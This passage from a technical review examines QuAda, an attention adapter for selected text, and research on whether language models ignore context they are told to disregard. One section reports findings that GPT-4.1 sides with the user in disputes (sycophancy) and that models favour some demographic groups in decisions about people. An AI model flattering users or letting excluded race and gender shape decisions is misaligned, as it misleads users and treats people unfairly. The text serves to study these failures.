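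| Llama, exclusion | 25.0 / 3.2 | 63.4 / 3.9 | 88.0 / 4.2 | 93.2 / 4.4 |
| Llama, combination | 31.2 / 3.1 | 56.0 / 3.5 | 79.4 / 3.8 | 82.6 / 3.8 |
| Llama, pronoun | 27.5 / 2.5 | 81.6 / 4.0 | 40.0 / 3.2 | 94.8 / 3.8 |

QuAda has the highest multiple-choice score on every task for both models. On exclusion, it beats trained repetition by 7.0 points for Qwen and 5.2 for Llama, and chance would not easily produce gaps that large. For Llama, its lead is 3.2 points on combination questions and 0.2 on single-passage questions, so those results are closer to ties.

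The written scores are less one-sided. Trained repetition does slightly better than QuAda for Qwen on single passages (4.5 against 4.4), and trained markers do slightly better for Llama on pronouns (4.0 against 3.8). On tasks other than pronouns, trained repetition is at most 0.3 behind QuAda. On this evidence, neither trained repetition nor QuAda is clearly better for getting a model to write answers from selected paragraphs.

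QuAda has a clear advantage over trained repetition when the user selects a pronoun. Trained repetition gets only about 40% of these questions right, because a copied "it" doesn't show which "it" the user selected. QuAda gets 90.2% and 94.8%, even though the selection is a single token.

### How reliable the written scores are

The judge's correlation of 0.75 with human ratings is based on 25 answers per task. If Zhang and colleagues pooled all 125 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.82. They don't report a correlation for each task, and one based on only 25 answers would be very imprecise.

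Random errors by the judge mostly cancel out over 500 answers, but a bias towards one method would not. The trained models learned from answers written by the same language models that wrote the benchmark's reference answers. They may have picked up the reference answers' style, and GPT-4o-mini might give them higher scores for it. On single passages, Qwen with trained markers scores 4.1 for written answers, close to the 4.3 for untrained repetition, but it gets only 44.8% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 83.2% for untrained repetition. Either the judge overrates the trained model's written answers, or restating a marked passage is easier than choosing among four plausible options.

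Such a bias would mainly inflate the gap between trained and untrained models. It should matter less when comparing QuAda with trained repetition, since both learned from the same answers.

The models' answers are also partly random. Zhang and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, where each token is sampled according to its probability, so a second run would give somewhat different scores. They report one score per method and no error bars, so small gaps in either measure deserve little weight.

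### Larger models

Zhang and colleagues trained QuAda on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Even the smallest got over 90% right on three of the five tasks and averaged about 4.0 for written answers. The largest reached 98% to 99% on questions about one or several passages and averaged 4.5 for written answers.

The adapter has more weights in larger models. If its width stayed at 256 and all these models have a head size of 128, it would have about 44 million weights for the smallest model, which has 336 query heads, and 252 million for the largest, which has 1,920. The adapter's size probably doesn't explain the improvement, because its width mattered little for the 3-billion-parameter model.

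But the experiment doesn't include the other methods. A larger model might also do better with a copied passage or markers, which could shrink QuAda's advantage. Fourteen billion parameters is also still small by current standards.

### What the training contributes

Zhang and colleagues trained some of the baselines much more than others. For PASTA, they only reranked the attention heads on their own data and kept the best 25. They changed no weights, so it is no surprise that the scores barely changed.

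For markers, they added two new tokens to the vocabulary, one for the start of a passage and one for the end. They trained only the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's first layer. The two embeddings together have 4,096 trainable weights in Qwen and 8,192 in Llama. QuAda has more than 16,000 times as many in both models.

The repetition baseline got much more help. It uses both a copy of the passage in the prompt and an adapter, an extra network that Zhang and colleagues added to every attention head to modify tokens in the copy. They don't report the adapter's size. It seems to act only on the copy. If it also marked the original passage, the model could locate a selected pronoun, and its pronoun score would probably be well above 40%.

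The difference between untrained and trained repetition gives a rough estimate of the effect of training, and the difference between trained repetition and QuAda does the same for QuAda's design. The figures are percentage points on the multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Gain from training repetition: Qwen | Gain from training repetition: Llama | Further gain from QuAda: Qwen | Further gain from QuAda: Llama |
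|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 6.8 | 17.6 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Several passages | 22.0 | 25.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Exclusion | 70.6 | 63.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Combination | 39.0 | 45.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Pronoun | 9.4 | 8.2 | 50.4 | 54.8 |

On exclusion, most of the improvement comes from training enough weights on suitable examples. Qwen did worse than guessing when given an unlabelled copy of the passage, but scored 85.8% after training with the same kind of copy. The extra network may have helped just by letting the model recognise the copy as the marked text, which the prompt never explained. QuAda's design adds a moderate improvement on most tasks and accounts for nearly all of the improvement on pronouns, where the selection's position is essential.

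The split is only rough because training repetition also meant adding a network to every head. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the data either, for example by training on fewer items, on unchecked items or on four of the five tasks. They take the high scores to confirm the training set's quality, but the benchmark came from the same pipeline as the training set and may share its flaws.

The experiments also lack a control, a model trained on these items without being told the selection. Slobodkin and colleagues trained such a model on their news articles. A control here would show how many questions a model can learn to answer from patterns in the data alone. For instance, if the option saying that the text is insufficient is almost never right, a model that learns to avoid it can raise its score from 25% to 33% by guessing. QuAda scores far higher than that, so most of the improvement must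 come from reading the selection, but without the control we can't tell exactly how much.

### Labelling text and looking away from it

To find out which half of QuAda matters more, Zhang and colleagues trained versions for Qwen with only the query change or only the value change. They kept the total number of trained weights the same, so the full version's better results didn't come from being larger. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy and scores for written answers on the four tasks that go beyond a single passage.

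| Task | Query change only | Value change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several passages | 58.4 / 3.7 | 92.8 / 4.3 | 94.6 / 4.3 |
| Exclusion | 49.6 / 3.8 | 87.6 / 4.1 | 92.8 / 4.2 |
| Combination | 44.6 / 3.0 | 75.0 / 3.4 | 85.8 / 3.5 |
| Pronoun | 69.4 / 3.7 | 91.6 / 4.1 | 90.2 / 4.1 |

For exclusion, changing the values gives 87.6%, while changing the queries gives only 49.6%. This is surprising because changing the queries can directly lower a passage's attention scores, so it seems the obvious way to make a model ignore the passage.

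The value change can't depend on what the user asks for, because $E_v$ receives only the stored value of a selected token, which the model computed before it read the request. The passage on patient privacy gets the same change whether the user wants a summary of it or a summary of everything else. So the change can only work as a label, and the rest of the model, whose weights never changed, has to combine that label with the wording of the request. When the user wants the selected text excluded, labelling it seems to matter more than reducing attention to it.

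A model with only the value change can still end up giving the marked passage less attention. Once the request's tokens have picked up the label in an early layer, their queries in later layers will be different, and this may lower the passage's attention weights.

The multiple-choice format may also favour labels. In the item about neurotransmitters, the wrong options restate the passages that the user excluded. These options are easier to reject if the model can detect which passages are marked, particularly because the facts are real and a model can choose a wrong option from memory. Writing a summary of the remaining text doesn't involve rejecting such options. The written scores fit this explanation, because the query change alone gets 3.8 on exclusion and the value change alone gets 4.1, a much smaller gap than in the multiple-choice scores.

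The attention maps at first seem to show that the model excludes a passage by giving it less attention. In the map for exclusion, the marked passage is paler than the text around it, which means it gets less attention. In the maps for one or several passages it is darker, and in the map for combination the selection stands out while the related text keeps some attention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that QuAda adjusts attention to suit the instruction, which seems right but incomplete.

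But those maps come from the full version of QuAda, and they show one item per task, averaged over all heads, which can hide a few heads that still attend strongly to the excluded passage. The maps also show only the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. A token contributes $\alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j$ to the head's output, and QuAda changes $\tilde{v}_j$ as well, so a passage that looks pale on the map could still have a noticeable effect. The same map for the version with only the value change would help show whether the label makes the model attend less to the passage, or whether the model still attends to it, recognises it as excluded and leaves it out.

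The full version, which makes both changes, has its largest advantage over the value change alone on combination tasks, at 10.8 points. In these tasks the model has to find the selection and then go back to the unselected text, so control over attention may be more useful there. On pronouns, the value change alone scored 91.6% and the full version 90.2%, a difference too small to mean much, although Zhang and colleagues write that the full version beats both alternatives on every task.

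*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) describes a loosely parallel adapter for image tokens. Its main experiments adapt only the values, and an extra test also covers keys. The tasks are too different for this to count as confirmation.

### Is training essential?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training is essential for these tasks. But training lowered some scores, contrary to their claim that the trained version of every method consistently beats the untrained one. Training the markers lowered Qwen's exclusion score from 26.4% to 7.8% and its combination score from 26.0% to 23.0%. The written scores for both tasks also fell. Choosing new heads for PASTA lowered Qwen's exclusion score and Llama's single-passage score by about two points each.

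Qwen scored 7.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have favored the wrong options. It probably learned that markers mean "use this text", which was right for about four-fifths of the training items. But a marker that stays the same for every request need not fail, since QuAda's value change also stays the same. The more likely problem is that two embeddings gave this model too weak or too crude a signal, since it had trouble even with single passages.

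The same method worked much better on Llama. Training just 8,192 numbers raised its exclusion score from 21.0% to 63.4% and its pronoun score from 29.6% to 81.6%. The original model evidently had most of the skills it needed but lacked a clear sign of what the user had selected.

This makes it more unfortunate that the obvious baseline is missing, ordinary fine-tuning with markers in the text. Zhang and colleagues could have trained all of the model's weights on the marked chats, or used LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices alongside the existing weights, with about as many trained weights as QuAda. Instead, the comparison is between QuAda, with 75 million trained weights, and a method with 4,096. It can't show whether QuAda does better because it works on positions inside the attention calculation or because it trains far more weights.

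There is good reason to expect fine-tuned markers to work. Slobodkin and colleagues used them to get models to follow highlights, and Focus Instruction Tuning taught models to use or ignore a named feature through ordinary fine-tuning on opposite instructions. Llama got far with two embeddings, so fine-tuned markers might well come close to QuAda on all five tasks, including pronouns, because a marker also shows a position.

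Even then, QuAda would keep a practical advantage, because it can reuse stored keys and values that the model would have to recompute if markers were added. QuAda adds some computation, and Zhang and colleagues give no timings, but it could save a lot of computation when the selection is early in a long chat.

The evidence that untrained methods can't work is also limited. For attention steering, it rests on PASTA with 25 heads chosen for an unrelated task. Newer methods, such as SEKA, the key-changing method from Li and colleagues, do better at emphasis without any training. A version called AdaSEKA combines several sets of changes to suit the request in the prompt. A steering method would need something like this to distinguish "use" from "ignore", but nobody seems to have tried it on exclusion. For now, the results support only the narrower claim that small models from 2024 needed training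 to handle these tasks with the methods tested.

The NeurIPS version of the paper doesn't seem to change this. In its abstract, Zhang and colleagues make the same claims as in the preprint and mention no further experiments. Nobody appears to have replicated the results independently, so every QuAda score comes from the group that designed the adapter, the training data and the benchmark.

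## How well models ignore text they have already read

QuAda's multiple-choice scores on exclusion tasks measure how often a model picks the right option, but a model can answer correctly even when the excluded passage affects it.

The strict test is to compare the model's answer with the blinded baseline, its answer when the passage is deleted. If the model ignores the passage, deleting it should not change the probabilities of the possible answers.

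### What a correct answer can hide

Suppose a chat compares three suppliers. The user marks a passage that recommends supplier C, then asks the model to ignore that passage and say which supplier looks best. The table gives invented probabilities for the model's answer.

| Answer | Passage deleted | Passage present, request to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 15% | 10% |
| Supplier B | 80% | 55% |
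| Supplier C | 5% | 35% |

Supplier B is the most likely answer in both runs, so a multiple-choice test that records only the top choice would not detect a problem. But the recommendation has made the model seven times as likely to choose C, and the odds of B against C have dropped from 16:1 to about 1.6:1.

Logarithms make such shifts easy to compare. For two possible answers $a$ and $b$, the distance from the blinded baseline is

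$$\left| \log\frac{P_\theta(a \mid H, \mathcal{R}, U)}{P_\theta(b \mid H, \mathcal{R}, U)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(a \mid H_{-\mathcal{R}}, U')}{P_\theta(b \mid H_{-\mathcal{R}}, U')} \right|$$

where $H_{-\mathcal{R}}$ and $U'$ are, as before, the chat and the request for the blinded run. Here the distance is $|0.45 - 2.77|$, or 2.32.

Zhang and colleagues sample one answer per question instead of taking the top choice, so a shift like this would lower their average score. But hard questions would lower it too, and without the baseline we can't tell which one lowered the score.

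Leakage can even raise a score. Someone checking a calculation might ask the model to ignore the result given earlier in the chat and work it out again. If the earlier result is right and the model copies it, the answer counts as correct, but the user doesn't get the independent check they wanted.

Asking the model whether a passage affected its answer is a poor substitute for deleting the passage and checking whether the answer changes. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) looks for words whose removal changes the output even though the model predicts that it won't. It also measures how much the log probability of the whole response changes when a word is removed from the prompt, which suits longer answers. The same calculation would work for a marked passage.

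### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

Christian and Mazor applied the strict test to decisions about people. They used 65 scenarios, such as whether to approve someone's loan application or promote them. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, for a total of 520. Each also had a blinded version that left out race and referred to the person as "they". Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 answered yes or no.

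The researchers measured the answers in logits, which here means the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A 50% chance of "yes" is 0 logits, 73% is 1 logit, and 95% is about 3. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. GPT-4.1's probabilities varied between identical calls, so the researchers averaged 50 calls.

The table shows the average distance from the blinded answer, in logits.

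| Request | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only from a redacted version given in the same chat | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the baseline. The worst was asking GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without the information, which gave answers whose odds differed from the baseline by a factor of about 10,000. Large distances don't always change the decision, though. An answer that moves from 5 to 9 logits goes from 99.3% to 99.99% "yes".

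The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black applicants under the first three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women became slightly stronger when the model was told to ignore gender. With the redacted version, race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect.

An instruction can narrow the gap between groups and still move the answers for every group further from the baseline. Suppose the baseline, the model's answer with gender hidden, is 1.5 logits, and the answers for two applicants who differ only in gender are 1 and 2. If the instruction moves both answers to 4, the gap disappears, but each is now 2.5 logits from the baseline instead of 0.5.

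Some of the distance from the baseline may come from the wording of the instruction. The baseline apparently consists of one blinded version of each scenario with the ordinary request. If the sentence about ignoring race and gender makes a model more favourable to everyone, the distance grows even when race and gender have no influence. Qwen's answers were more favourable than the baseline on average, and the instructions increased this difference. Adding the same sentence to the blinded scenarios would separate the effect of the wording from the influence of race and gender.

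Some cases are harder to explain this way. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits. When the researchers asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicants' race and gender, it favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits. The model seems to have overcorrected, as people sometimes do when they try to allow for a bias they can't measure.

The redacted version is the closest of these tests to a marked passage. The researchers asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race and gender, then supplied a correct rewrite as if the model had written it. They told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to think only about the redacted text. A chat program could similarly repeat the permitted text at the end of a conversation, but on this evidence, doing so wouldn't reliably give the answer the model would have reached without the excluded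 passage.

In other respects the comparison is looser. The user names race and gender in the instruction instead of marking them in the text, and they appear in several places, including the pronouns. A marked paragraph has clear boundaries, so it might be easier for a model to ignore. Focus Instruction Tuning taught models to ignore a named feature, but the models here had no such training.

### Asking a copy that has not seen the text

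Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. The copy sees only that prompt, so it can't use any context the prompt leaves out.

The models didn't use the tool often. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called it 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. Their redactions were also imperfect. GPT-4.1 never mentioned race or gender explicitly, but about a third of the prompts it wrote after this instruction still contained "he" or "she". Sometimes a model left the question out of its prompt, as though the copy could see the earlier conversation.

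To test the idea without these mistakes, the researchers supplied a correct redaction and the copy's answer. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. Their answers were closer to the blinded baseline than with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

The method worked less well for disputes between the user and someone else. In 60 disputes, the models read both sides' accounts and chose a side. GPT-4.1's support for a position was on average 9.34 logits higher when the user held it. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person instead, by 5.94 logits. When it received an answer from a copy of itself that didn't know which side was the user's, it followed that answer in 79% of cases (83% when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models are sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but a seven-point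 gap is weak evidence for that.

This method works better for marked passages than for race or gender. The chat program has the token positions, so it can build the redacted prompt without relying on the model to identify what to remove. For a self-contained request, the program could show the user the copy's answer directly. If the program instead passes the answer back to the model that read the excluded text, that model might change it.

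### What later text has already absorbed

An instruction to ignore a passage may also come too late to work, because the text after the passage already carries some of the passage's content.

Ding's experiment on corrected statements used 200 short texts built from ten templates. One text reads "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." It then continues "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding measured how likely the model was to write "Thursday" compared with "Monday".

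A model might favour "Thursday" just because the word appeared recently. The first sentence of the control texts therefore says that the dinner is on Thursday. The difference in the model's answers between the two versions shows how much the corrected statement itself affects them.

In eight of nine models, the old value had a pull of 0.6 to 2.3 nats, which multiplied its odds against the new value by 1.8 to 10. The pull only measures the difference from the control, so these models may still have preferred "Monday" in most cases. The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from the old value.

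Ding then blocked parts of the attention calculation to see how the old value reached the answer. In five of the eight models, preventing the answer from attending to the old statement didn't reduce the pull. It stayed at 110% to 208% of its original size, so in some models it grew a lot. Preventing all later text from attending to the statement left at most 21%. In these models, the old value mostly reached the answer through the text in between, including the correction. (The paper's main text counts six such models, apparently including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no pull toward the old value.)

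The other three models, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-7B, relied more on reading the old statement directly. When Ding stopped the answer from attending to it, at least about half of its influence disappeared.

Ding's main experiment also shows direct reading. It uses sentences that readers misunderstand at first, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Until "ran", the deer seems to be what the man is hunting. After such a sentence, models were more likely to treat the noun in a new sentence as an object too. When Ding replaced the vectors for "the deer" with ones from a version with a comma after "hunted", nearly all of this effect disappeared in the two largest models tested this way. The original vectors, computed before "ran", still encoded the wrong reading, and the models used them when processing later text.

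### What this means for adapters that act at the request

QuAda can interfere when the model reads an excluded passage directly while processing the request or writing the answer, but it can't remove information from that passage that is already in the model's representations of later paragraphs.

Such spreading may affect Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that Zhang and colleagues tested most closely. In Ding's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was one of the five models in which the old value reached the answer through later text. Blocking the answer's direct access to the old statement in that model increased the pull by 64%. Ding didn't test the other model, Qwen2.5-3B, on corrections, but the larger Qwen2.5 models that showed a pull read the old statement directly.

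This is only a reason for suspicion. A correction is about the same fact as the statement it corrects, so the model is likely to connect them. It is less likely to carry details from a paragraph on patient privacy into a following paragraph on human oversight. Ding's models also weren't trained for the task or told to ignore anything, while a trained adapter might learn to discount information carried from a marked passage into later text. QuAda's exclusion scores were about the same for Llama and Qwen, so if more information leaks in Llama, it rarely changes which option the model picks.

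Researchers could help settle this by placing the same excluded passage either just before the request or several paragraphs earlier, and measuring the distance from the blinded baseline in each case. If later text carries the leakage, that distance should be smaller when the passage comes just before the request.

The sure remedy is to delete the passage and reprocess the text that follows it. Ding similarly argues that adding a correction is less effective than removing the statement it corrects. Reprocessing gives up QuAda's saving in computation, but it is probably worthwhile when a decision must not depend on the excluded text.

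### Text that has nothing to do with the question

Irrelevant text can affect a model's answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put unrelated text in front of simple prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". Adding "Computers are useful" before that prompt lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1 logits.

Averaged over many facts, short unrelated sentences slightly increased the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring alternative in Qwen2.5-7B and reduced it in the other four models. An unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens reduced the lead in all five, by 0.7 to 1.3 logits.

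Adding one irrelevant sentence to maths word problems also reduced accuracy, from 57.8% to 40.8% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 90.0% to 84.0% for Qwen2.5-72B. These models had to answer immediately, but smaller models lost accuracy even when they worked step by step. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 64% to 47% and Mistral-7B from 66% to 38%.

As in Ding's experiments, blocking direct attention to unrelated text didn't always remove its effect. Kukreja and colleagues stopped the attention heads in the middle third of each model from attending to the unrelated text from the final token. This raised the right answer's score by at most 0.17 logits. Replacing the same heads' outputs with those from a run without the unrelated text recovered 41% to 90% of the drop in four of the five models. The unrelated text had evidently changed the calculation in ways that didn't depend on these heads reading it at the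 last step.

Blocking attention more selectively worked better. The researchers identified about ten heads per model, around 1% of all heads, that attended to irrelevant text while giving less support to the right answer. Blocking the final token's attention to the context in just those heads recovered about 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. The final token's direct attention to the context therefore accounts for a substantial part of the harm, at least in some heads.

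This method requires specifying which text is unwanted. When the prompt contained both useful and irrelevant text, blocking the selected heads from both lowered the probability of the right answer in three of the five models. A user's mark would identify the unwanted text, so it would be natural to try the method on exclusion tasks.

The same study tested a stronger intervention, replacing the final token's vector in a late layer with the one from a run without the distracting text. This recovered 98% of the lost accuracy on average. For exclusion tasks, however, the intervention requires running the model without the excluded passage, so a program could just use the answer from that run.

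An assistant that is clearly told to ignore a passage might do better than the models in these tests, because nobody told those models to ignore the added text and most were base models with little training in following instructions. But much of the added text was on an unrelated subject. An excluded passage should be harder to ignore, because it usually concerns the same subject as the question and may contain a plausible answer.

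### Naming the thing to avoid

A request to leave something out often has to mention it, which can cause trouble. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tested this with 2,500 prompts that have an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". Each prompt asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for exactly one English word and told it not to use the obvious one. The model answered each prompt 16 times.

How often the model broke the rule depended on how likely the word was in the first place. When its probability without the instruction was below 20%, the model used it in 5% of answers. When the probability was at least 80%, it did so in 44%. If $P_0$ is the word's original probability, the fitted chance of a violation is

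$$\sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

which gives about 5% when $P_0$ is 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 1. Individual prompts varied widely around this curve.

In most failures, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability too little. In 27% of all failures, it raised the probability. That also happened in 13% of successes, so an increase is a warning sign but doesn't guarantee failure. The difference between success and failure appeared only in the last few of the model's 28 layers, where some parts of the calculation still pushed strongly toward the forbidden word.

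The task is rather unfair because there is no good one-word name for the capital of France other than "Paris", so any answer either breaks the rule or is a bad one. In an exclusion task, the remaining text usually supports a good answer. The model also learned about Paris in training, so deleting text from the prompt wouldn't remove that information, whereas a marked passage may be the only source of what the user wants left out.

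The result is more relevant to how a chat program tells the model which text the user selected. An instruction such as "Ignore the part about data breaches" names the unwanted content again just before the answer, and so does a request that includes a copy of the passage. A recorded position identifies the passage without repeating it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* recommends not naming the forbidden word but doesn't test alternative wordings.

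### Many earlier versions of the same fact

Ignoring old information gets much harder when there is a lot of it. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a long list of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". The list covered 46 categories, each with up to 400 successive values, with entries from different categories mixed together. The model had to give the latest value for every category and ignore the earlier ones.

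Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. Until accuracy collapsed, most errors were older values from the right category. Prompt length wasn't the only cause. With the list unchanged and 125 or more updates per category, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but its accuracy was below 5% when it had to report all 46.

Wang and Sun then inserted instructions into the list, such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art". At 100 updates per category, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points for most models and lowered it for GPT-4.1 mini. Errors clustered around the instruction, and models tended to pick values from just before it. The instruction seems to have drawn attention to the entries it was supposed to cancel. Telling models to concentrate on the later entries hardly helped either.

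The researchers did improve accuracy by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asks for the current values, the assistant answers with invented ones, and the user starts a new list. With this exchange in place, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 updates per category as it normally was at 30 to 45.

That is a clear improvement but far from complete forgetting. The fake exchange came 120 entries before the end, leaving only two or three values per category after it. If the model had ignored everything earlier, it should have done about as well as on a list with three updates per category, where the larger models made almost no errors. The trick also applies to all the earlier text, so it couldn't exclude one paragraph and keep the ones around it.

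In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a similar test on 39 models, including some of the strongest from 2025. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% when each category had three values to 3% when it had 300. They also scored each model over the whole range, giving equal weight to each tenfold increase in the number of values. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 91% of the maximum, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% and GPT-5 53%.

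The overall scores need some caution because they can hide large differences. On the companion task of recalling the first value, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o1 have the same overall score, but at 300 values GPT-5 was right only 38% of the time, while o1 was always right. Still, the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the latest value is large, which suggests that this weakness is more severe in some strong models than in others.

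Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to explain this. The o1 model, which reasons step by step, tied for first at recalling the first value but came 35th of 39 at recalling the latest. Wang and Sun also found that reasoning versions of models were usually no better than the ordinary ones. The two studies disagree about model size. Larger models resisted old values better in Wang and Sun's tests, but Chattaraj and Raj, who relied partly on estimated sizes for proprietary models, found no clear relationship.

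Newer models may do better on these lists, but they still have the general problem. In Hayashi and Shin's tests, GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 were both much more accurate when the irrelevant parts of a long conversation were missing.

Chattaraj and Raj used lists with hundreds of competing entries and did not tell the model to ignore the old ones. Ignoring a single marked passage is far easier. The lists are more like a long working chat in which a budget or deadline has changed many times. If the user marks one outdated figure and asks the model to ignore it, the model must still distinguish the current figure from all the other outdated ones.
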